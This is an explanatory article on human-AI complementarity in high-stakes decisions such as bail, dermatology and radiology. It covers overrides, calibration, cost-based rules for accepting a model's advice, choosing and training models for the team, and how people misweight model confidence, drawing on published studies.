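# Human-AI complementarity in high-stakes decisions: model accuracy, team performance and overrides

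## A person deciding with a model's advice

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person with a model's advice decides better than either the person or the model would alone. Researchers study it mostly where mistakes are serious and a person makes the final decision, such as when a judge sets bail, a physician makes a diagnosis, or a loan officer reads a credit score. The model may be a simple points table or a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and writes out its answers. In both cases the model gives advice, and the quality of the final decision depends partly on how the person uses that advice.

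### A judge and a physician

At an arrested person's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which allows release with no money down, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out. At some hearings the judge also has a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many US courts use. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine inputs, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The PSA converts points for these inputs into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing court and one for the chance of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Dane County feeds the scores into a fixed formula, which recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

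In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they committed to an answer before seeing the one given by CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited. They could then keep their answer or change it. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that rise may come from having a second chance to answer, since no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The study also used written vignettes rather than live patients.

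In its simplest form, a model's advice consists of the answer it rates most probable and its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*). Real tools often provide less. CORA showed an answer and sources but no confidence. The PSA gives a score that represents a probability but does not show the probability itself. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a score of 1 on both scales corresponded to a success rate of roughly 90% in the places where the tool's developers built and checked it, but a court that has just adopted the tool does not yet know its own rate.

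The person can accept the model's output as the final decision or set it aside and decide alone. Bansal and colleagues allow only these two choices, which keeps the mathematics simple. People also blend the output with their own judgment, as when a judge who leans towards a signature bond sees a recommendation of high cash bail and settles on a small sum. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that blending can produce an answer that neither the person nor the model started with, such as the average of two estimates or a new diagnosis. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found people blend with a predictable error, relying on the algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more and too little when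 it was worth less.

An override is a final decision that differs from the model's output. A judge who ignores the output may still reach the same answer, so deciding independently does not always produce an override. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a trial in Dane County that randomized whether the judge saw the PSA report. Decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the report and 75.5% of cases with it. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the report, and a court that counted agreement as reliance would badly overestimate how much its judges rely on the tool. When the judge saw the report and overrode the recommendation, the decision was usually more lenient. The judge chose a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail in 17.1% of these cases, and did the reverse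 in 7.4%.

### Three systems and two standards

Any claim that a model helps is a comparison among three systems: the *person alone*, who decides without the model's output; the *model alone*, whose output is taken as the decision; and the *team*, in which the person sees the output and then decides. Evidence of how one performs does not show how another performs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, notes that a tool may predict reasonably well but no better than judges, that it may do better than judges but fail to improve their decisions when they get it as advice, and that even a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

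There are two standards for the team. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call synergy, means that the team does better than both the person alone and the model alone. If L is the average loss from errors on a set of cases, the two conditions are:

- augmentation: L(team) < L(person)
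- complementarity: L(team) < the smaller of L(person) and L(model)

The CORA study meets only the easier condition. By the study's counts, 87.5% of CORA's own answers were correct (644 of 736), so physicians who had copied every answer would have scored about five points higher than the 82.6% they reached by using their judgment. An older experiment on classifying pictures of birds, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, met both conditions. People alone got 81% right, the model alone got 73%, and the two together got 90%.

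The right standard depends on the choice being made. Augmentation is the test for whether to give the decision maker a model. It is the only test needed in bail, where the decision belongs to the judge and nobody proposes handing it to a points table. If judges decide better with the PSA than without it, a lack of complementarity is no reason to withhold it. Complementarity is the test for whether to keep a person involved when the model could be left to decide, as when a clinic considers letting software sort routine skin photographs. If the team cannot beat the model there, the physician's time adds no accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because, in the latest pooling of experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that teams on average beat people alone but fall short of the better of person and model.

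Complementarity is also a limited standard. As Ferrario and colleagues note, it is purely relative, so a weak person and a weak model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if the team still performs poorly. Computing it requires the true answers, which arrive after the decisions, if at all. It also doesn't account for how long the person took, and a good average can hide a group of defendants or patients for whom the team does worse.

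### Errors, confidence and what a model is trained to do

In this hypothetical example, a model estimates each of 100 people's risk of missing court. The court releases all of them, so it later becomes known who missed court and who didn't.

| Risk the model assigned | People | Missed court | Model's answer | Its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | will appear | 90% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | will appear | 70% |
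| 60% | 20 | 12 | will miss | 60% |

The model predicts that the 20 people in the bottom row will miss their court date. Eight of them appear, and these are false positives. If the judge had followed the model, they would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. Of the 80 people predicted to appear, 12 do not, and these are false negatives. The model is right about the remaining 80 of the 100 people, an accuracy of 80%.

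That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that predicted "will appear" for everyone would score 76% and be useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against raw accuracy for this reason, and add that the cut-off between high and low risk is a value judgment. In the example, lowering the cut-off from 50% to 25% adds the middle row to the predicted misses. False negatives fall from 12 to 6, false positives rise from 8 to 22, and accuracy drops to 72%, below that of the useless model. A court that especially wants to avoid missed hearings might still prefer the lower cut-off, but accuracy doesn't reflect that preference because it counts every mistake as equally bad.

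The model in the table is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It was correct on 54 of the 60 answers it gave at 90% confidence, 14 of the 20 at 70%, and 12 of the 20 at 60%. If it had assigned the bottom row a risk of 90% instead of 60%, its answers and accuracy would be the same, because both figures are above the 50% cut-off, but a judge would expect 18 of those 20 people to vanish when only 12 do. Calibration matters to a team because the person uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer or work through the case themselves.

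Developers usually train a model for accuracy by minimising its average log loss, which Bansal and colleagues describe as the most popular choice for the purpose. For each past case, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Confident mistakes are therefore penalised heavily. For the 20 people in the bottom row, the average penalty is 0.67 per person if the model states a risk of 60%, and 0.98 if it states 90%. This pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs. But ordinary log loss doesn't account for whether a needless bail order is worse than a missed hearing, and it gives a case that the judge would have decided without the model the same weight as one where the judge accepts the model's output.

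With a language model, the confidence a user sees is often just a rating that the model writes when asked. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) had three low- to mid-priced models diagnose skin conditions from patients' own photographs and rate their confidence from one to five. When the best model rated a diagnosis five, at least one of three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the worst model. Each model's ratings for its first choice averaged a little over four, and were nearly the same for photographs the dermatologists found easy and ones they found hard. The dermatologists often disagreed with each other, so their diagnoses are an imperfect standard, and the test did not include the makers' strongest models. Still, a physician who planned to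 take over whenever such a model reported doubt would rarely be prompted to do so.

### Why a person stays in the decision

One reason to leave the decision with a person is legal, since rules in some fields forbid full automation. Courts that use the PSA present it as advice from the start. In a leaflet for the public, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the Arnold Foundation says that a judge will always make the final decision. Another reason is accountability. In his talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) observes that people may want to "hold someone, rather than something, accountable", even where the human decision is not the best available. Both reasons apply even if the model is more accurate than the person.

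The remaining reason, that the person may have information the model lacks, does depend on accuracy. The PSA is built mostly from criminal history, so someone with a clean record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low, as APPR itself points out. The judge can read the charge and the police officer's affidavit, and can hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's family and work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as further examples of facts the algorithm doesn't receive. They also list things that can sway the judge's decision but carry little or no information, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

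The classic illustration is the broken-leg example of Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgment with statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. A statistical table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly drop the estimate to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90%.

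Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but replied that these too should be counted and checked against what happened. Recht reports a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, covering 136 predictions, in which mechanical rules were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, roughly level in 48%, and clearly behind in fewer than 6%. Experts did not find enough real exceptions to make up for their other mistakes. Recht thinks this result is nearly inevitable when only the average score counts. If two people look identical in the recorded data, the best available prediction for both is then whatever usually happened to people like them, which is a statistical question.

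His argument holds for a fixed set of recorded data, so a person can still add something when a relevant fact is missing from the record. That opportunity is shrinking. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so the model's input may include facts that a clinician once noticed and a formula missed. How much the person still adds has to be measured for each task and each model.

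Someone setting up a system in which a judge or physician decides with a model's advice does well to start by estimating the harm from a false positive, the harm from a false negative, and the value of an hour of the judge's or physician's time. These estimates determine how confident a model should be before its answer is accepted. They also determine which model is best, so the choice of model comes after them. The next step is to estimate how much better the team could do than the person alone and the model alone. If the two make the same mistakes on the same cases, no workflow can improve much on either. If the possible gain looks worthwhile, the designer then decides which cases reach the person and what appears on the screen. A trial compares the team with the person alone and, where handing over the decision is a real option, with the model alone. After launch, someone has to keep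 monitoring overrides and errors, because the cases and people's habits change and suppliers replace their models.

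## Putting a cost on mistakes and on the person's time

Bansal and colleagues give a rule for when to accept a model's answer that accounts for both mistakes and the person's time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses β points, where β is at least 1. Deciding alone also loses λ points for the effort, whether or not the answer is right, while accepting the model's answer takes no effort. A person who decides alone is right with probability a.

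| | Final decision is right | Final decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Decide alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

### When to accept

Let p be the model's confidence, and suppose for now that p really is the chance that its answer is right. Accepting earns 1 point with probability p and loses β points otherwise:

- value of accepting = p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

Deciding alone works the same way with a in place of p, minus the effort:

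- value of deciding alone = a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The person should accept when the first value is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

- accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

A right decision scores 1 + β points more than a wrong one, so λ/(1 + β) is the cost of the effort as a share of the cost of a mistake. It is also the largest drop in accuracy worth accepting to avoid the effort. The table lists this value for λ = 0.5.

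| Person's accuracy (a) | Cost of a mistake (β) | λ/(1 + β) | Accept from a confidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

A larger penalty for mistakes, β, raises the confidence threshold for accepting the model's answers, so the model is useful in fewer cases. Take the 100 hypothetical defendants from the previous section, for whom the model gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, 20 at 70% and 20 at 60%. A judge who is never wrong earns 0.5 points per case by deciding alone, after losing half a point for the effort. Accepting an answer at 90% confidence saves that effort but leads to a mistake one time in ten, so it earns an average of 0.8 points with β = 1, 0.6 with β = 3 and 0.4 with β = 5. The judge should therefore accept those 60 answers when β is 1 or 3, but decide all 100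 cases alone when β is 5.

That result depends heavily on the judge being perfect. As β grows, the threshold rises towards the judge's accuracy, a, but never passes it. A judge who is right 80% of the time should accept the 60 answers at 90% confidence however costly mistakes become, because the model is more accurate than the judge on those cases. High stakes make a model useless only if the person is at least as accurate as the model on the cases where the model is confident.

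An effort cost of 0.5 is also very high for courts and clinics. Only the ratio of the effort cost to the cost of a mistake matters, so both can be in dollars. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 227 radiologists, puts the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a mistake costs $100 more than a correct decision, the threshold is ten percentage points below the radiologist's own accuracy. If it costs $1,000 more, the threshold is one point below. For serious decisions, then, the rule is close to "accept when the model is more likely to be right than the person", and most of the difficulty is in knowing those two probabilities.

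### When the assumptions fail

The model uses the same accuracy, *a*, for the person on every case, but skill varies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some datasets, the errors of people and AI systems cluster around different abilities. On one dataset, Hidden Agenda, the two sets of errors hardly overlap. Replacing *a* with the person's accuracy on the kind of case at hand accounts for this variation.

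A person's accuracy may be lowest where the model is unsure, because people and models often struggle with the same cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that among X-rays with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists' estimates rose and fell with the model's. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on cases where the model reports 60% confidence. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, using the overall 90% gives a threshold of 65% for accepting the model's answer, so the judge decides those cases alone and earns 0.1 points on each, on average. Using 80% gives the correct threshold of 55%, and accepting the model's answer would earn 0.2.

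If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, p in the rule should be the accuracy the model has actually shown at that level of confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on medical questions. GPT-5's confidence was slightly below its accuracy, while a Mistral model was right about half the time with confidence close to 100%. A physician who is right 90% of the time and trusts the Mistral model's stated confidence would accept nearly every answer. With λ = 0.5 and β = 5, the physician would lose about 2 points per case, compared with 0.1 when deciding alone. Both models are now dated, so a hospital needs figures for the model it plans to use.

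Correcting a model's stated confidence doesn't help much if that confidence is the same for good and bad answers. After correction, every answer from the Mistral model would carry a confidence of about 50%, and the physician would decide every case alone. People can sometimes do better by learning which kinds of case a model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who may learn to override Autopilot depending on the road, the weather or sun glare.

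Real users don't always make the rational choice. To allow for this, Bansal and colleagues suggest assuming that a user accepts advice above the threshold only with some probability q. The average value of such a case is then q times the value of accepting plus (1 − q) times the value of deciding alone. This accounts for people who reject good advice. To include people who accept bad advice, we also need a probability of accepting below the threshold.

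Radiologists can rely on AI too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, so these figures may not apply in ordinary practice. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight. A designer therefore has to measure whether the users of a particular system rely on it too much or too little.

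Even a rational user may apply a different threshold when others are watching. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that a worker who is penalized for visibly relying on AI will ignore some advice that would have improved accuracy, and that a reward has the opposite effect. In the payoff table, a penalty of s points for accepting advice raises the threshold by s/(1 + β).

### Checking before accepting

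The most worrying assumption is that a person who accepts the model's answer does no checking. Bansal and colleagues warn that in real settings "the policy that we studied can be dangerous". A model with a good record can still fail when the cases change, and people who stop thinking about its confident answers may hand over responsibility to it without noticing.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the missing option. The person checks the output at a cost, catches a wrong answer with some probability, and then works the case alone. If a check costs v and catches a share d of wrong answers, it is better than accepting unchecked when

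- (1 − p) × d × [(1 + β)a − λ] ≥ v

The left side is the chance of catching a mistake multiplied by what the person gains, on average, by redoing the case. For example, suppose β = 5, λ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, and a check costs 0.1 and catches 60% of wrong answers. Without the option to check, the person should accept the model's answer when its confidence is at least about 82%. With that option, they should decide alone below about 67%, check between 67% and 97%, and accept unchecked above 97%. A quick, effective check can therefore make a model useful in cases where accepting its answer unchecked would be too risky.

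The benefit of checking depends on how good the person is at it. In this example, someone who catches fewer than about one in five wrong answers gains nothing by checking an answer at 90% confidence. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in this ability can make a rational worker switch abruptly from checking to not checking. Their formula assumes that a check never leads the person to reject a right answer, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of checking.

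### When the two kinds of mistake differ

A single β makes a needless bail order as bad as a missed hearing. To separate them, let F be the cost of a false positive, N the cost of a false negative, and r the risk that the defendant will miss court, with each cost measured against the correct decision. Ordering cash bail has an expected cost of (1 − r)F, and a signature bond has an expected cost of rN. Cash bail is the cheaper choice when

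- r ≥ F/(F + N)

The 25% cut-off in the previous section therefore suits a court that considers a missed hearing three times as bad as needless bail. People can easily confuse the cut-off with the ratio of the costs. In an example in the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a missed bad loan costs 5 and a refused good loan costs 1. The example sets the cut-off at 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

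Changing the cut-off is usually simpler than retraining the model. Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little effect on the models that some standard methods produce.

The judge must still choose between accepting the answer and deciding alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of defendant, deciding alone has an expected cost of

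- λ + (1 − a) × [rN + (1 − r)F]

The judge should accept the model's recommendation when its expected cost is no higher than that of deciding alone, including the judge's time. Setting both F and N to 1 + β gives back the original rule. With N = 6, F = 2, λ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the judge should accept a recommendation of a signature bond when the risk is at most 12.5%, accept one of cash bail when the risk is at least about 54%, and decide alone in between. The judge should therefore require at least 87.5% confidence from the model that a defendant will appear, but only about 54% that a defendant will not, so a single confidence threshold for both answers would send the wrong cases to the judge.

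### Who should set the costs

People who make decisions tend to use their own costs unless someone sets others. A tired physician feels the effort directly, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient. Huang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a worker for whom success is worth 14 points more than failure. For the institution, the difference is 26 points, and only 30% of the worker's effort counts as a cost. Suppose the worker is right 75% of the time and working a case takes 2.5 points of effort. If checking the AI's answer isn't an option, the worker should accept it when at least 57% confident that it is right, but the institution would want at least 72%. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker is therefore rational to accept its answer, but the institution would do better if the worker worked the case.

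In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) treat it as a fault in the incentives whenever a person accepts the AI's answer but would have been more accurate alone. That goes too far when the time saved is valuable, such as when a physician spends it on another patient. When the time saved isn't valuable, they propose a bonus for correct answers that people reach alone. A bonus of λ/a compensates for the effort on average and moves the threshold for accepting the AI's answer back up to a.

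Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Without a bonus, participants accepted the model's answer 50.5% of the time and got 64.3% of pictures right. A bonus available on every picture cut acceptance to 13.0%, but accuracy fell slightly, to 63.2%, and some participants said they chose to "solve" pictures just to collect it. A bonus offered only when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3%. On pictures where people tend to outperform the model, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This group also classified fewer pictures and reported a heavier mental load. Pay can change how people use a model, but the researchers acknowledge that effort and individual accuracy are hard to measure, which makes the right bonus hard to set.

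Another approach is to infer how experts weigh different errors from the decisions they make. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' stated probabilities with their recommendations for follow-up, and estimated that the typical radiologist treats a false positive as half as bad as a false negative. This implies a cut-off probability of one third for recommending follow-up. The estimate describes radiologists' behavior, though, and patients might weigh the errors differently.

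The body accountable for the decisions is best placed to set the costs, after consulting the people harmed by mistakes. A software supplier has no standing to decide how many needless bail orders are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing, and if each judge decided, the costs would depend on who was sitting that day. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that the formula behind Dane County's bail recommendation already includes the jurisdiction's tolerance for misconduct by released defendants. Writing the costs down separately lets people challenge them.

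### Why one set of costs is not enough

Even a careful choice of costs will be uncertain, and the right figures can change from case to case. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out that a low cut-off suits preventive treatment with mild side effects, while major surgery calls for a higher one. Patients' own preferences matter too. They describe decision curve analysis, which measures a model's usefulness at a range of cut-offs. At a cut-off t, the net benefit per person is

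- (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of people

The table applies this to the same 100 defendants, and compares following the model with giving everyone the same decision.

| Cost of a missed hearing relative to needless bail | Cut-off | Net benefit per 100: follow the model | Cash bail for all | Signature bond for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 |
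| 3 to 1 | 25% | 10.7 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 4.0 | −52.0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 75% | 0 | −204.0 | 0 |

The model helps at the two middle ratios. At 9 to 1 it does no better than requiring cash bail for everyone, and at 1 to 3 it does no better than giving everyone a signature bond. These comparisons work only within a row, because Millard and colleagues caution against comparing or averaging net benefit across cut-offs without further assumptions. The same method can assess a team by counting the errors in the team's final decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare judges with and without the PSA over a range of cost ratios.

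The value of a person's time should also be given as a range. Agarwal and colleagues did not know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, so they calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI at many possible costs. For one lung finding, airspace opacity, leaving almost all cases to the AI was best if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. At high enough costs, it was best to involve a radiologist in 51% of cases. A hospital could use such results without agreeing on an exact figure, as long as it could agree whether its costs were above or below the point where the best division changes. It should choose the plausible range before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the costs that make a favoured system look best.

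## Choosing the model: is the most accurate one the most helpful?

The more accurate of two models can be the wrong choice for a hospital or court, though they will usually prefer it. The person working with the model accepts only some of its answers, and its accuracy on the rest has no effect on the final decisions.

Suppose a physician is right 95% of the time, loses 0.2 points for the effort of deciding a case alone, and loses 3 points for a mistake (a = 0.95, λ = 0.2, β = 3). Under the rule in the previous section, the physician should accept a model's answer when its confidence is at least 0.95 − 0.2/4 = 90%. Two models are available. Each gives some confident answers and some unsure ones, and each model's confidence matches its accuracy.

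| Per 100 cases | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 40, of which 97% are right | 70, of which 96% are right |
| Unsure answers | 60, of which 82% are right | 30, of which 60% are right |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 88% | 85.2% |
| Cases the physician decides alone | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Average points per case, team | 0.712 | 0.768 |

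Accepting an answer at 97% confidence earns 4 × 0.97 − 3 = 0.88 points on average, and accepting one at 96% earns 0.84. Deciding alone earns 0.6. The team with Model 1 therefore averages 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.712 points, and the team with Model 2 averages 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.768.

Model 1 is more accurate overall because it does much better on its low-confidence cases. The physician works through those cases anyway, so the extra accuracy there doesn't help. Model 2 is nearly as accurate as Model 1 on high-confidence cases, and it has far more of them.

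The less accurate model can be the more helpful one, but in this example Model 2's advantage comes entirely from saving the physician time. Per 100 cases, the team makes slightly more mistakes with Model 2 (4.3 instead of 4.2), but the physician has 30 fewer cases to work through. If each of those cases takes $10 of the physician's time, Model 2 saves $300 and adds a tenth of a mistake. Model 1 therefore becomes the better choice once a mistake costs more than $3,000, as many missed diagnoses would.

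### Training a model for the team

If only the accepted answers matter, a developer could train a model to do well on those and ignore the rest. Bansal and colleagues tried this by replacing log loss with the team's expected utility, which is its average number of points under the payoff table. This measure gives the same score to all cases where the model's confidence is below the threshold, because the person decides those cases alone. The model can improve its score only by changing which answers it is confident about or by getting more of those answers right.

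The experiments used two synthetic datasets of 10,000 points each and four real ones: 1,000 German credit applications, 9,861 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 6,172 defendants' records showing whether they reoffended, and 21,139 hospital stays from the MIMIC database, where the task was to predict whether the patient would die. The researchers trained a linear model and a small neural network on each dataset. No people took part; the researchers simulated a person who always decided correctly. They set λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold for accepting the model's recommendation was 75%, and deciding every case alone earned 0.5 points per case.

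The researchers measured the results in two ways. Realised utility applies the payoff table to each decision. Expected utility instead scores an accepted answer by the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. The table shows the linear model's results, first after ordinary training and then after training for the team.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
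|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| MIMIC | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Synthetic, two moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Synthetic, built for the study | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

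Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Realised utility fell on all four real datasets for both the linear model and the neural network. The only sizeable gains in realised utility came on the synthetic dataset the researchers built to illustrate their argument.

The strangest result is on the FICO data, where the model trained for the team had low confidence on every applicant and left every case to the person, so both of its scores are exactly 0.500. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible, because the original model's expected utility was 0.487, less than the person would earn alone. But the original model's realised utility was 0.575. A person who accepted its confident answers would have done better than one who worked every case, so the new training discarded a useful model. The retrained model also did worse on the reoffending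 data, earning 0.500 against the original's 0.520.

The two measures disagree because of how expected utility treats confidence. Suppose a user accepts ten answers at 80% confidence, and eight are right. Under the payoff table they earn 8 − 2 = 6 points, or 0.6 each. The expected-utility formula gives 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, an average of 0.36. If the model's confidence in the same ten answers were 100%, its expected utility would rise to 0.6, although no decision would have changed. The measure therefore rewards exaggerated confidence whenever the model is right more than half the time, although Bansal and colleagues write that it encourages calibrated confidence. The retrained models did make more high-confidence predictions.

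To check whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch, the researchers cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched the possible linear models exhaustively. Choosing the model with the best expected utility still lowered realised utility on every real dataset. When they searched directly for the best realised utility, it rose on new cases by 0.005 points on MIMIC and 0.007 on the reoffending data, but fell slightly on the two credit datasets. Models more helpful than the most accurate one do seem to exist, but on real data the improvement was tiny.

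The worked example at the start of this section therefore remains the best support for the paper's claim. The logic is sound, and the experiments do not show that training for the team helps on real cases. The paper's own answer to its title question also softened. The abstract of the preprint says "No", while the published abstract says "not necessarily", a phrase that the preprint's introduction already used. (Other researchers train models to choose for themselves which cases to hand over, an approach that a later section covers.)

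All of this assumes that people read the model's confidence correctly and act on it. They often don't, so an accurate model can fall short in other ways too.

### Well-calibrated advice that people ignore

People may give too little weight to a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether exaggerating the confidence would help. Participants recruited online answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm, or guessing a person's income from census data. They marked their answer on a sliding scale between the two options, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then revise their answer. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated, rather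 than the output of an AI model.

Participants changed their response only about half the time. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) explains that they tended to respond to advice at 80% to 90% confidence and to disregard advice at 60% to 70%. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to build a statistical model of how people react to advice, and then searched for the way of restating confidence that would lead to the best final answers. They kept the recommended answer the same and changed only the confidence shown:

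- shown confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(αA + β′))

Here A is the natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, and α and β′ are the two numbers to choose (β′ is unrelated to the cost of a mistake). When α = 1, people see the original confidence if β′ = 0. If β′ is raised to 1, a confidence of 70% is displayed as 86%, and the displayed confidence never falls below 73%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly showed each one either the original or the exaggerated advice. Stanford HAI reports that exaggeration improved accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. In a repeat with British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

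The advice was more accurate than the average participant on all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Making an expert follow advice more could easily do harm. Suppose the physician from the start of this section uses Model 1, and a designer applies the formula with α = 1 and β′ = 1. The 60 answers that are right 82% of the time now appear with a confidence of about 93%. A physician who believes that figure will accept all 100 answers, and the average score will drop from 0.712 to 0.52, which is lower than the physician would score without the model.

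Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experts or study how people adapt over time, and that the method misleads users and isn't ready for practical use. A physician who found out that the displayed confidence was inflated would have good reason to stop trusting it. A buyer can learn from the experiment that two equally accurate models may lead to different decisions if one is rarely confident enough for anyone to pay attention.

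### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also respond to an accurate model without making better decisions, as happened in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Radiologists saw predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 model that reads chest X-rays, on only some cases. The experiment measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, and CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

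The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing CheXpert's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when it indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. People who use information rationally should not become less accurate when they see a prediction, because they can ignore it if it is unhelpful.

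Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to double-counting. The radiologist and the model use the same X-ray, so when both base their estimates on the same faint shadow, the model's estimate adds little information. The radiologists behaved as if it were independent evidence. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a shadow leads the radiologist to estimate a 30% risk for this patient. The model also gives 30%, entirely because of the same shadow. The right estimate is still 30%, but someone who treated the two estimates as independent and gave both full weight would arrive at 62%.

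The radiologists did not go that far, because they also gave the model too little weight. The researchers' best-fitting description of their behavior uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

- final log odds = 0.26 × (model's log odds − log odds of the base rate) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log odds)

For the patient above, this gives a final estimate of about 40%, which is over the one-third cut-off at which a typical radiologist recommends follow-up. The model's prediction contains nothing new to this radiologist, but it raises the estimate above the cut-off, so the patient gets a follow-up that neither the radiologist alone nor a correct combination of the two opinions would have recommended.

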